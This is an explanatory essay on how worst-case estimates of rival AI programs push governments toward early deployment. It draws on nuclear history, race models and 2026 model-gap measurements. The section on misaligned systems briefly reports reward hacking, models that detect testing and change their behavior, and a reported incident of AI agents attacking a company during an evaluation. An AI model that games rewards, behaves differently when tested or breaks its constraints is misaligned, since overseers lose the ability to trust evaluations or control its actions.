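# Worst-case assumptions about rival AI programs and the pressure to deploy early

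## What does it mean to assume the worst about a rival's AI program?

Worst-case assessment means planning around the most threatening estimate of a rival that the evidence allows, rather than the most likely one. Military planners have worked this way for decades. Governments and technology companies can do the same with artificial intelligence (AI), because they know little for certain about what their rivals are building. The rivalry between the United States and China draws the most attention, but companies within a single country also have to guess at each other's progress.

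Most of the worry is about two kinds of AI system. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would do most mental work about as well as capable people. Many researchers expect it within a decade, and a few think it already exists. Superintelligence would be far more capable than people at nearly all mental work. Some officials and executives believe that the first to build such a system will gain an overwhelming advantage. If they also assume that a rival is close, they have a reason for hasty deployment, which means putting an AI system to use before its developers finish the checks they would otherwise make. American worry grew after the Chinese company DeepSeek released strong models in January 2025, but the reasoning is much older than AI, and its steps are easiest to see in the early nuclear age.

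### From secrecy to early deployment

In autumn 1949, soon after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, President Truman had to decide whether to order a crash program for the hydrogen bomb, which officials called "the super". Brien McMahon, the senator who chaired Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, urged him to go ahead. McMahon's letter to Truman (November 1949) contains nearly the whole chain of reasoning.

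Washington did not know how much the Soviets were spending on atomic weapons, and American and British intelligence had just misjudged the date of the first Soviet bomb by three years. McMahon concluded that the United States did not dare assume the Soviets were doing anything other than working on the super with all haste. He warned that "if we let Russia get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain", and so he saw delay as indefensible. The Atomic Energy Commission had planned on a super by about 1958, and McMahon wanted the country to do in two years what it had planned to do in eight. He also rejected holding back in return for a Soviet pledge without inspection. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) reached the same conclusion in a memorandum that month, writing that a Soviet monopoly on the weapon "would be intolerable" and that American restraint would not stop others from building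 one.

Truman sided with them. When Scientific American published *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* in 1975, its editors wrote that the scientists he overruled appeared to have been basically correct. But McMahon's fear had some basis. In August 1953 the Soviets exploded a large bomb that drew part of its energy from thermonuclear fuel.

By 1967, assuming the worst about a rival had become official doctrine. In *Mutual Deterrence*, a speech he gave as US Secretary of Defense, McNamara (1967) said that planners must be conservative about both a potential aggressor's capabilities and its intentions, and that security depends on "assuming a worst plausible case". His aim was a nuclear force that could absorb a surprise attack and still destroy the attacker. A missile can serve that aim without being fired, but an AI system gives its owner little until somebody runs it. A government that acquires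 one as insurance therefore has a reason to run it, which may cause an accident.

The same reasoning applies to AI. A rival does its most advanced work in private. Outsiders can test the models it releases, but Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, observe that AI "escapes easy counting" in a way that planes and missiles do not, and that measurements of what a model can do are imprecise and often inaccurate. Analysts therefore end up with a wide range, such as six months to three years before the rival has a dangerous system. Planners who want to be safe assume six months, and some decide that the result would be unbearable if the rival got there first. Each month of testing then seems to give the rival an extra month to get ahead, and a check that seemed prudent when the rival was three years away now seems too risky.

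*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts the last step in economic terms, arguing that the prospect of coming second reduces the value of waiting. According to the paper, policy writers such as Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essay on superintelligence reportedly had influence in Washington, treat rigorous safety testing as an "alignment tax" that the United States cannot accept. This oversimplifies Aschenbrenner's position. Rendall and colleagues quote him arguing that a healthy lead would let the country "cash in" part of it to get safety right. But a worst-case assessment puts the lead near zero, leaving little or nothing to trade for safety.

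Historical evidence supports the idea that this kind of pressure changes behavior. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, which found that strategic pressure led decision-makers to proceed with nuclear tests and deployments without adequately evaluating the risk. This is an analogy, and AI developers may behave differently. A planner can also reject any step in the reasoning toward early deployment, for instance by accepting that a rival may be close but judging that second place would be survivable.

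### Capability, intention and stakes

Someone who assumes the worst about a rival may be overestimating what it can do now, what it intends, or how much would be lost if it came first. Judging each one takes different evidence, and it's easy to confuse them.

Capability is the easiest to measure, because published models and known stocks of computer chips provide some evidence. Intention is harder. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) identifies four assumptions behind the view that a country should race. These are that AGI is feasible soon, that controlling it while competitors do not would bring domination over them, that national security depends on who gains that power, and that some other actor is racing or likely to race. If a capable rival is not trying to build AGI quickly, the urgency goes away. McMahon inferred what the Soviets were doing from what they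 could do and from what he thought would make sense for them. In the published text of his letter, he cites no direct evidence of a Soviet super program. He points out that German scientists in Russia had studied reactors suited to making tritium, a fuel for the bomb, and he reasons about what the Kremlin's "logical strategy" must be.

The stakes depend largely on whether AGI would give a country what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote his definition of this as technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable [one] to achieve complete world domination". The argument that it would is roughly that AGI could automate most labor, and that large groups of AI systems working together could greatly speed up science and economic growth. A country far ahead in wealth and technology could then turn that lead into military superiority.

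Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead would be enough to dominate a rival. If AI improves through a series of levels, a country with level-30 AI could plausibly dominate one at level 15, but it is much less obvious that it could dominate one at level 29. Leads may also be hard to keep. On a five-level scale of cybersecurity, where the top level means being able to hold off a well-resourced state's highest-priority operations, AI companies generally sit at level 2 or 3, so a rival government could steal a leading model. It could also sabotage or bomb the data centers that run the model. But a small lead might widen quickly if AI systems start to improve AI research itself, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open how likely that is.

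Because AI work can be stolen, a rival may be closer than its own research would suggest, but coming first may also bring a smaller advantage than people fear. A planner who counts only the first effect makes worst-case assumptions about both the rival's progress and the advantage of coming first.

### When the system itself may be misaligned

A government might reasonably rush to deploy AI to avoid being dominated by a rival if the only danger were a faulty product. Rushing is much harder to justify if the AI could be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend, because a misaligned AI would harm the side that rushed as well as its rival.

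Rendall and colleagues explain why this kind of fault is easy to miss. Developers train models by rewarding behavior that stands in for what they want, and capable models often find unintended ways to collect the reward. Good behavior during training also reveals little about why a model behaved well, so it may act differently in use. Some frontier models, the most capable of their time, can frequently tell when someone is testing them and sometimes adapt their behavior. Rendall and colleagues cite reports of a July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation, as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules meant to constrain them. Developers who hurry give up the time needed to find such faults.

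Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if racing doubles the speed of AI development, each generation of models is replaced in half the time, so researchers have half as long to study it or use it for safety work. They also use a model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer is safe only while the capability of its systems stays below the level it knows how to handle. Tests can reveal that the developer is about to exceed that level, but they don't help if it won't stop, and a government convinced that a rival is about to win is unlikely to let it stop.

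It matters a great deal whether planners believe they can control what they build. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), Anthony Aguirre thinks that governments take that control for granted, as they would with other technologies. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman find a tension in the case for racing. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), they argue that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage only if its capabilities grew extremely fast, which is also when people are most likely to lose control of it. If they are right, planners who raise their estimate of what a rival would gain should also raise their estimate of the danger from their own system. It's not clear that planners would. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang, in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, warn that officials might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative was lagging behind.

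### How an estimate turns into a decision

A small example shows how much can hang on the estimate of the rival. All of its figures are invented.

A government has a new AI system ready. If it deploys the system now, it runs a 10% risk of catastrophe. If it waits a year for testing and repairs, that risk falls to 2%. During the year, however, a rival may come first, and the government counts that outcome as 0.4 of a catastrophe. Call the chance that the rival comes first during the wait *p*. Deploying now has an expected cost of 0.10. Waiting has an expected cost of

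0.4*p* + 0.02(1 − *p*)

where the left-hand term is the loss if the rival wins and the right-hand term is the remaining risk from the government's own system if it does not. The two options cost the same when 0.38*p* = 0.08, which gives a *p* of about 21%. Above that, deploying now looks better.

| Estimated chance that the rival comes first | Expected cost of waiting | Expected cost of deploying now | Choice |
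|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.058 | 0.10 | Wait |
| 21% | 0.10 | 0.10 | Even |
| 50% | 0.21 | 0.10 | Deploy now |

Two advisers can therefore agree completely about the danger of their own system and still give opposite advice.

Because *p* combines capability with intention, it can rise from 10% to about 50% without any extreme estimate. One adviser might put the chance that the rival could have a comparable system within the year at 40%, and the chance that it would rush to deploy it at 25%, which together give 10%. A colleague who leans toward caution on both questions and answers 70% each time arrives at 49%, which is enough to reverse the decision.

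The threshold also depends on how bad the government thinks a rival's victory would be. If it considers that 0.8 times as bad as a catastrophe, deploying early looks better once *p* passes about 10%. If it considers that only 0.1 times as bad, deploying early never looks better, because losing would be no worse than the risk the government already takes by hurrying.

The example also favors haste because it treats early deployment as removing the threat from the rival altogether. If the rival later deploys a dangerous system of its own, the government has taken a 10% risk for much less benefit than calculated.

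### The rival can do the same sum

Suppose the rival has the same figures and the same fears. Both sides wait if each puts the other's chance of coming first at 10%, but both deploy if each puts it at 50%. The world then faces two 10% risks of catastrophe instead of two 2% risks. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 19% instead of about 4%. Each side's estimate can also raise the other's. A government that learns its rival puts *p* at 50% should expect the rival to deploy, so its own estimate of *p* rises toward 100%. Equilibrium models of races cover this interaction in full.

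The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the classic account of the security dilemma in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). He defines it as a situation in which much of what a state does to make itself safer leaves other states less safe. Britain, for example, needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy that large threatened every country with a coast or colonies, whatever Britain intended.

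Jervis thinks the strongest driver of the security dilemma is how much a country would lose by holding back when the other side does not. A country that could withstand that loss can wait to see what the other does, and need not act at the first ambiguous sign of menace. His example is the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of the crash program thought the American margin of safety was wide enough to survive a Soviet lead, and its advocates did not. They disagreed about the stakes, so better intelligence about Soviet laboratories would not have settled the dispute.

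How much a government's estimates of its rival matter depends on the game the two sides are playing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the racing view as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a lone racer gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Racing is then the better choice whatever the rival does, so a government doesn't need to guess what the rival will do. To account for the added danger of catastrophe, they lower the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1, but racing is still better than being left behind. That would change only if a shared disaster were worse than losing to the rival, a possibility they raise in a footnote and set aside.

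*The Manhattan Trap* instead describes a trust dilemma, in which both sides would prefer mutual restraint. The invented example is also a trust dilemma. A government does better by waiting if it is sure its rival will wait (0.02 against 0.10), and by deploying if it is sure its rival will deploy (0.10 against 0.40). The better choice depends entirely on its guess about the rival, so worst-case assessment can do the most damage in this kind of dilemma.

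Jervis thought that people who do not understand the security dilemma make it worse. They believe they can "play it safe" by arming when in doubt, because they do not see that their precautions alarm the other side. He cites a 1903 British army memorandum about rival railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared the results if Britain built, if Russia built and if both built, and recommended building, but it left out the possibility that neither would. Jervis did not think reassurance was always right, however. Between the wars, British leaders took Hitler for a man with limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of their views about what had caused the First World War, and the policy they based on that belief helped destroy Europe.

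## What can a government or a company find out about a rival's AI?

A government or company can gauge how close a rival is by testing its released models, counting its chips, studying satellite images of its data centers, watching whom it hires, and spying on it. Most of this evidence reflects what the rival had some months ago. The models it is using internally today are the hardest to learn about, and they matter most to someone who fears coming second.

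### Published models

The best evidence about a rival's AI is usually a model that outsiders can run themselves. Many Chinese companies release open-weight models, publishing the trained parameters so that anyone with enough computing power can download and test them. They often publish a technical report too. As a result, outsiders can know more about how a Chinese company trained its model than about how an American one did. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a large database of AI models, marks its entry for DeepSeek-V3, including the amount of computation used in training, as "confident", and its entry for OpenAI's GPT-5 as "speculative". It lists no computation figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. An analyst in Beijing therefore has less of this kind of evidence about American models than an analyst in Washington has about Chinese ones.

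Developers choose which results to report and have an incentive to choose flattering ones. Independent tests that run each model on the same tasks avoid this problem, but only if someone conducts them and publishes the results. In Just Security, a former official who led AI diplomacy at the State Department calls US government testing of Chinese models "slow and sporadic". CAISI, the government's testing center, tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but the official then saw the results languish internally. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has operated since 2023, but Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, from July 2026, was the first Chinese model to get a standalone assessment from it.

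Language is also an obstacle. Epoch AI has warned that it may cover Chinese models less well than others, because its staff find it harder to discover models through Chinese-language documents and websites.

### Chips, data centers and hiring

Large models need huge numbers of specialized chips, so analysts try to count them. Sales figures and customs records cover the legal trade but miss smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies use abroad. Data centers elsewhere in Asia have long rented capacity to Chinese customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from late November 2026. After the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on such rentals, some of the region's capacity reportedly sat idle, and Z.ai, the Beijing company behind the GLM models, reportedly delayed its releases. If those reports are right, rented chips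 mattered a good deal, and a count of imports would have missed them. Counts for a single company are even less reliable. Outsiders' estimates of DeepSeek's stock in early 2025, for example, differed widely.

Satellite images help because a large data center is hard to hide. Analysts can see its buildings, cooling equipment and electrical substation and estimate how much power it could use. An AI chip, with its share of cooling and networking, draws very roughly 1 to 2 kilowatts, so a 100-megawatt site could hold about 50,000 to 100,000 of them. But the images don't show which chips are inside, who is renting them, or whether they are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

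Job advertisements and professional profiles can give earlier hints. A company that suddenly recruits many specialists in a method it has never published on is probably planning something, although an outsider can't tell whether the plan will work. Companies learn more from hiring than governments do. A researcher who moves from one California laboratory to another knows roughly what her former colleagues have tried, even if she never shares a document. Moves between leading American and Chinese laboratories are probably rarer, so rival American companies may understand each other better than the two countries do.

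### Why AI is harder to count than missiles

AI capability is harder to estimate from the outside than missile strength. Missiles need launchers, their test flights are visible from far away, and a country with twice as many missiles is roughly twice as threatening. Chips are the nearest equivalent in AI, but developers get very different amounts of capability from the same number of chips.

Knowing only how much computation a rival used to train its AI can be misleading about how capable that AI is. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, into one score. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about five times as much computation to train the original GPT-4, released in March 2023, as DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025. Yet GPT-4 scores about 126 on the index and DeepSeek-V3.2 about 146. xAI's Grok 4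 scores about 147, although it may have taken more than 100 times as much computation as DeepSeek-V3.2. Epoch AI marks its entry for Grok 4's computation as speculative.

Better training methods probably account for much of this, and a new method can be almost impossible to detect from outside. It may be an idea that a dozen people know and that takes a few hundred lines of code to apply. Unreleased models are just as hard to detect. Epoch AI's table lists Google DeepMind's "AI co-mathematician" as unreleased, and outsiders know about it because Google DeepMind announced it. If a company instead secretly spent six months using its best model to speed up its own research, satellite images would show the same busy data center as before.

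### What intelligence agencies add

Spies can sometimes learn things that outsiders can't measure, such as what a laboratory has held back and what its leaders plan to do with it. But informants exaggerate, stolen documents go out of date quickly in a fast-moving field, and intelligence agencies can publish little without exposing how they learned it. Agencies also make large mistakes, as they did in predicting when the Soviet Union would have its first atomic bomb.

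US intelligence agencies' public statements about China's AI are fairly general. In their 2025 Annual Threat Assessment, they said that Beijing wants to displace the United States as the top AI power by 2030 (BusinessWorld, *China poses biggest military, cyber threat to US, intel chiefs say*). In the latest assessment, released in March 2026, they called AI a "defining technology for the 21st century" and China "the most capable competitor" (Defense One, *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report*, 2026). A planner can't judge from these statements how urgent the race is, because they would fit equally well if China were two months behind or two years behind.

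The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that on September 8, 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from advanced US models through distillation. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Tom's Hardware notes that several leading Chinese laboratories deny that their progress depends on it. The dispute matters for estimating a rival's capabilities because a company that learns from a competitor's outputs can follow closely but not take the lead, and it may fall back once the competitor blocks its access.

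### How far behind are Chinese models?

Analysts usually give the gap in months, counting the time between a new model's release and that of the earlier American model that performed about as well. Besides Epoch AI's, the main public estimates come from two government bodies. UK AISI published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July 2026. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in May and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* in July. Epoch AI added a separate estimate for cyber skills in October, listed in *Open-weight models*.

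| Source and date | What it compares | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open and best closed models, many benchmarks | 4 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and leading US models, five fields | About 8 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Open and closed models, cyber tasks only | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and earlier US models | About 6 months overall, 4 on cyber |
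| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models, cyber only | 6 to 7 months |

CAISI's July figures measure the time between the release of GLM-5.2 and the releases of the American models CAISI judged similar to it. CAISI also tested Chinese models in 2025 but did not express the gap in months. It found that DeepSeek's models were behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. It later found that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when it was released in November 2025, but only a modest improvement on an earlier DeepSeek model.

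For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model available and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. It counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of simulated re-estimates of the scores. This is a generous test, and the gap grew from four months to six when Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score outright.

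UK AISI looked only at skills useful for cyberattacks. It gave each model 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and also ran models on simulated networks, including one where a 32-step attack on a company would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the 32-step attack, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The institute had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so on this evidence the gap narrowed. It says its setup probably slightly underestimates what open models can do, and it warns against extending the result to other skills.

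CAISI borrows a method from educational testing, in which the models are students and the tasks are exam questions. If a model has ability *θ* and a task has difficulty *δ*, its chance of solving the task is

1 / (1 + *e*^−(*θ* − *δ*))

A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a task has an even chance of solving it. CAISI estimates all the abilities and difficulties together, then converts the abilities to a scale on which an extra 400 points means ten times the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5 therefore had about 14 times the odds of DeepSeek's model of solving a given task.

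### Why the estimates differ

Estimates of a rival model's ability depend heavily on whether its developers could have prepared for the test. By DeepSeek's reported results, V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI, which chose its benchmarks before seeing any results, put the gap at eight months. On a public set of competition mathematics problems, V4 Pro solved 97% and Opus 4.6 solved 92%. On CAISI's own unpublished software test, V4 Pro scored 44%, Opus 4.6 scored 60% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Epoch AI cites this pattern as a reason to think its four-month figure is too small, and suggests that developers of open models may tune them more aggressively to public benchmarks.

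How close a rival's AI appears to be also depends on which skill is tested. In July 2026 the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third in the world for general ability. That same month, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that it was well behind the leading American models on cyber tasks. It reached step 17 of the 32-step attack on average, while the most capable American models reached 28.5. In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, it never managed to run code of its choice, while the best American models did so about 20 times. These results were preliminary, and Kimi K3's overall cyber score came from that single benchmark.

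The same set of scores can give different estimates of how many months a model trails the frontier. Companies release models every few weeks or months, so a trailing model's score rarely matches an earlier model's exactly. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01, lists three ways to measure the gap: counting from the nearest higher-scoring frontier model, counting from the nearest lower-scoring one, or comparing with a smooth line fitted through the frontier models. In Epoch AI's table, Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scores 151.6, between GPT-5 at 150.0 and Gemini 3 Pro at 153.5. It is five months behind counting from Gemini 3 Pro and more than eight months behind counting from GPT-5. The scaling01 post favors the smooth line, and CAISI also draws such lines.

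Some analysts compare benchmark scores instead of estimating the gap in months. In October 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3%, down from 15% early in the year, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. It used the LiveBench benchmark, on which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's model 83.4. Yet in late November, Tom's Hardware reported Artificial Analysis index scores of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for the best Chinese model, a gap of about 28%. New American releases and a change in how Artificial Analysis calculates its index account for some of the difference. But a percentage also means little without knowing how hard the test is, because leading models that already solve most of the tasks have little room to pull ahead.

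The estimates have also changed over time. The Korea Times reported in mid-September that Kimi K3 had slipped from third to ninth as American companies released new models. In late November, Tom's Hardware suggested that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind because of tighter rules on rented chips and stronger defenses against distillation. This is a journalist's projection and deserves less weight than the institutes' tests.

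### Open models and Chinese models

Several of these measurements compare open models with closed ones, which is not the same as comparing China with the United States, though people often read the results that way. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma are open and American, while Alibaba offers some of its Qwen models only through an interface that it controls.

In spring 2026 the difference between open models and Chinese models was small. Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus scored about 149 on Epoch AI's index, slightly below the open Kimi K2.6. The difference seems to have mattered more over a longer period. Epoch AI found that open models trailed the frontier by an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025. It also found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14, and that every model at the frontier in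 that time was American. Strong open models from American companies probably explain part of the gap between the two estimates, which may also use different rules for deciding when one model has caught up with another.

### Both sides are keeping more to themselves

All of these tests depend on companies making their best models available, and American companies increasingly do not. Epoch AI notes that leading closed laboratories sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Anthropic, for example, offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations in April 2026. CAISI was able to test it, and it scored 57% on the Chrome benchmark, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5 and 21% for GLM-5.2. A Chinese analyst who could test only public models would have had to guess the size of that advantage. American companies have also begun to hide more of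 the reasoning their models produce before answering, which makes distillation harder but leaves honest outside researchers with less to study.

China may be moving the same way. In July 2026, Chinese authorities met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models and toughening penalties for stealing AI technology, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). Concern about American models such as Mythos had strengthened the case for restrictions.

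Chinese companies have continued to release strong open models since then. TechInformed reported that Moonshot published Kimi K3's parameters after the talks, under a custom license. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August, and in October Epoch AI was treating it as the top open model for cyber skills. Beijing could still restrict later models.

If Chinese companies stopped releasing their best models openly, the measured gap between open and closed models would probably widen even if Chinese research had not slowed. Some American officials might conclude that they had more time. Others, knowing that they could no longer examine the best Chinese models, would have a wider range of possibilities to worry about.

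## Why do estimates of a rival tend to run high?

Estimates of a rival can run high mainly because the people who make them usually get into more trouble for missing a threat than for overstating one, and because some of the people who supply them benefit from alarm. Political scientists use the term "threat inflation" for presenting a danger as greater than the evidence supports, whether sincerely or for gain. It happens often enough to matter, but it's far from universal. For example, American intelligence agencies greatly overestimated the Soviet missile force around 1960, then underestimated its growth a few years later.

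### Unequal blame

Suppose an analyst believes that a rival is somewhere between six months and three years from a dangerous AI system, with every date in that range equally likely. Her best single guess is the middle, 21 months. But if the rival gets there sooner than she forecast, her superiors will want to know why she didn't warn them. If it gets there later, she may hear only some grumbling about wasted money. Say that each month of late warning costs her *a* in blame, and each month of needless alarm costs her *b*. To keep her expected blame as low as possible, she should forecast the date by which the chance that the rival has arrived is

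*b* / (*a* + *b*)

If both errors are equally bad for her, that chance is one half and she reports 21 months. If a late warning is four times as bad for her as an early one, the chance is one fifth and she reports 12 months. She hasn't invented any evidence, and she may not notice that she is skewing her answer.

Shading a forecast does more harm when someone else uses it. If a minister takes the forecaster's 12 months as a neutral guess and halves it to be safe, he will plan for six months, the bottom of her range, because both of them have allowed for the same risk. He could correct for this if he knew how far she had moved her estimate, but she has little reason to tell him.

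Missing a threat draws more blame than overstating one. Arms Control Wonk's *Failures of Intelligence* (2014) ranks failing to piece together warnings in time to stop a bad surprise as the most damaging kind of intelligence error. A surprise attack leaves casualties and leads to public inquiries. A false alarm can be hard to recognize, because a government that armed against an attack that never came may believe that arming prevented it.

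Soviet intelligence provides an extreme case. In 1981 the KGB began Operation RYaN, a worldwide search for signs that the West was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later said that officers abroad sent Moscow alarming reports they did not believe, because Moscow had asked for such reports and nobody wanted to leave something out. The reports then looked to Soviet leaders like independent confirmation of their own fears.

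### The missile gap

The best-known American overestimate followed the Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. In August 1958 US intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in 1960, and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962. Politicians and journalists warned of a "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it when he ran for president in 1960. Satellites began to photograph Soviet territory in August 1960, and by September 1961 the agencies had cut their estimate of the existing force to between 10 and 25 launchers. Even this was too high, since the Soviets had just four ICBMs when the United States had dozens, according to Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, an article that compares the episode with current fears about Chinese AI.

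Unequal blame probably explains some of this error, but it had other causes too. The 1958 figures described what Soviet factories could produce if the leadership chose a large program, and readers easily mistook them for a forecast of what it would do. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. U.S. Air Force intelligence also gave some of the highest figures, while Army and Navy intelligence gave much lower ones, and the Air Force stood to receive most of the new missiles that a gap would justify. The missile gap therefore illustrates the effect of self-interest at least as well as the effect of unequal blame.

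A rival's boasts can inflate estimates of its AI too. DeepSeek's own results for V4 Pro, for example, implied a much smaller gap with the leading models than the US government's tests did. A company that trails the leaders wants to look close to them, and nervous readers on the other side may readily believe its claims.

American analysts then underestimated the Soviet missile force they had earlier overestimated. In 1965 McNamara, the defense secretary who later made worst-case planning official doctrine, said publicly that the Soviets had given up trying to match the American missile force. By about 1970 the Soviets had more ICBMs than the United States. In 1974 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter reviewed the Pentagon's forecasts and found that they had been too low through most of the 1960s. Analysts who remembered the missile gap may have become wary of giving another false warning. If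 so, an embarrassing overestimate can change analysts' incentives for a while.

### Foreign nuclear programs

One Cold War episode can't show which way estimates usually err, so researchers have tried to count the errors in each direction. Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount published the best-known attempt, *Misestimation*, in 2014. They examined American intelligence on 16 of the 25 countries thought to have tried to develop nuclear weapons. Their conference draft, *Misunderestimation* (2006), reported that the United States had overestimated these programs much more often than it had underestimated them or judged them correctly. *Weapons grade*, Koch's magazine profile of Montgomery, reports nine overestimates among the 16, including Libya, North Korea and Iran.

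Montgomery and Mount attribute the errors mainly to policy, meaning that analysts' conclusions drifted toward what the government was already doing, and less to culture and organization. The errors are therefore weaker evidence for unequal blame than they appear. Montgomery's example of policy's influence is North Korea. American warnings about a secret uranium enrichment program became more ominous around 2002, as Washington adopted a harder line and President Bush named the country part of an "axis of evil".

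In *Politicization of Intelligence Reporting*, Latham models analysts who care about their careers and so bend their reports toward what the president already believes. Their errors should therefore follow the president's ideology. Unequal blame always pushes estimates upward, but an analyst who wants to please a president with few fears about a rival will give him a low estimate.

North Korea also shows how hard it is to judge whether an estimate was too high, because a researcher must first learn the truth, which may take decades. The enrichment warnings seemed dubious to Montgomery when he was interviewed in 2010. That November, North Korea showed the American scientist Siegfried Hecker a hall containing what its engineers said were 2,000 working centrifuges. This doesn't prove that the agencies' 2002 warnings were accurate when made, but it makes the case a poor example of an imagined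 threat.

Alexander Bollfrass, a nuclear security researcher, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from archival records. He wrote in Good Authority, a political science site, that underestimates of foreign nuclear programs had been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s. He calculated that American and British estimates were correct well over 90% of the time. He describes the exaggeration of Iraq's weapons in 2003 as a major exception.

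The two counts probably differ because they measure different things. Montgomery and Mount sorted their cases by country, so a country with one notorious exaggeration and many sound reports could be counted as an overestimate. Bollfrass scored individual estimates, so an agency that correctly reported "no decision yet" year after year would have a high success rate. Montgomery and Mount's cases also go back to Germany in the 1940s, before American forecasts improved between the late 1950s and the mid-1960s. They may even have missed some overestimates, because they left out states that worried Washington but never tried to build a bomb.

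Bollfrass's *Separating isotope facts from fallacies* compares American, British and West German assessments of the Indian and Argentine nuclear programs from the 1960s to the 1980s. Only a minority were clear overestimates. Bollfrass concluded that agencies did not habitually inflate the risk unless they expected an arms race.

India had such a rivalry with China, and later with Pakistan. In October 1964, days after China's first nuclear test, American analysts put the chances that India would decide to build nuclear weapons within a few years at better than even. They thought it could have about a dozen bombs by 1970, but India did not have such an arsenal for another two decades. Argentina competed with its neighbor Brazil more for prestige than for security, and Bollfrass found no sign that expectations of an arms race had inflated assessments of Argentina's program. However, this evidence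 covers only two countries, and he thinks that even in India's case analysts seldom assumed that one country's bomb must lead to another's.

This finding matters for AI because many people in Washington already see AI as a race, the condition under which Bollfrass found that overestimates became more likely.

He also separates capability from intention. The three governments usually described existing nuclear facilities accurately but did much worse at predicting what leaders would decide to do with them, and more raw intelligence about intentions did not reliably help. By that standard, an estimate that a Chinese model trails by six months deserves more trust than a claim that Beijing has decided to win a race to AGI.

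### Threats that agencies missed

Some of the most serious intelligence errors of the twentieth century were underestimates. At the end of the Second World War, US agencies thought 1953 the most probable date for a Soviet atomic bomb. Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, adds that Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, predicted it would take the Soviets 20 years, and that President Truman thought they would never manage it. The Soviets tested a bomb in August 1949. Groves's personal stake in the question lowered his estimate of Soviet ability, because a long delay would confirm how remarkable his own project had been.

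Houghton's later book attributes the failure to organization. According to Jackson's summary in *Book Review Roundtable*, the book argues that the United States judged the German bomb program well during the war because Groves controlled the whole intelligence effort, and judged the Soviet program poorly without such central control. If Houghton is right, neither blame nor interest explains the error.

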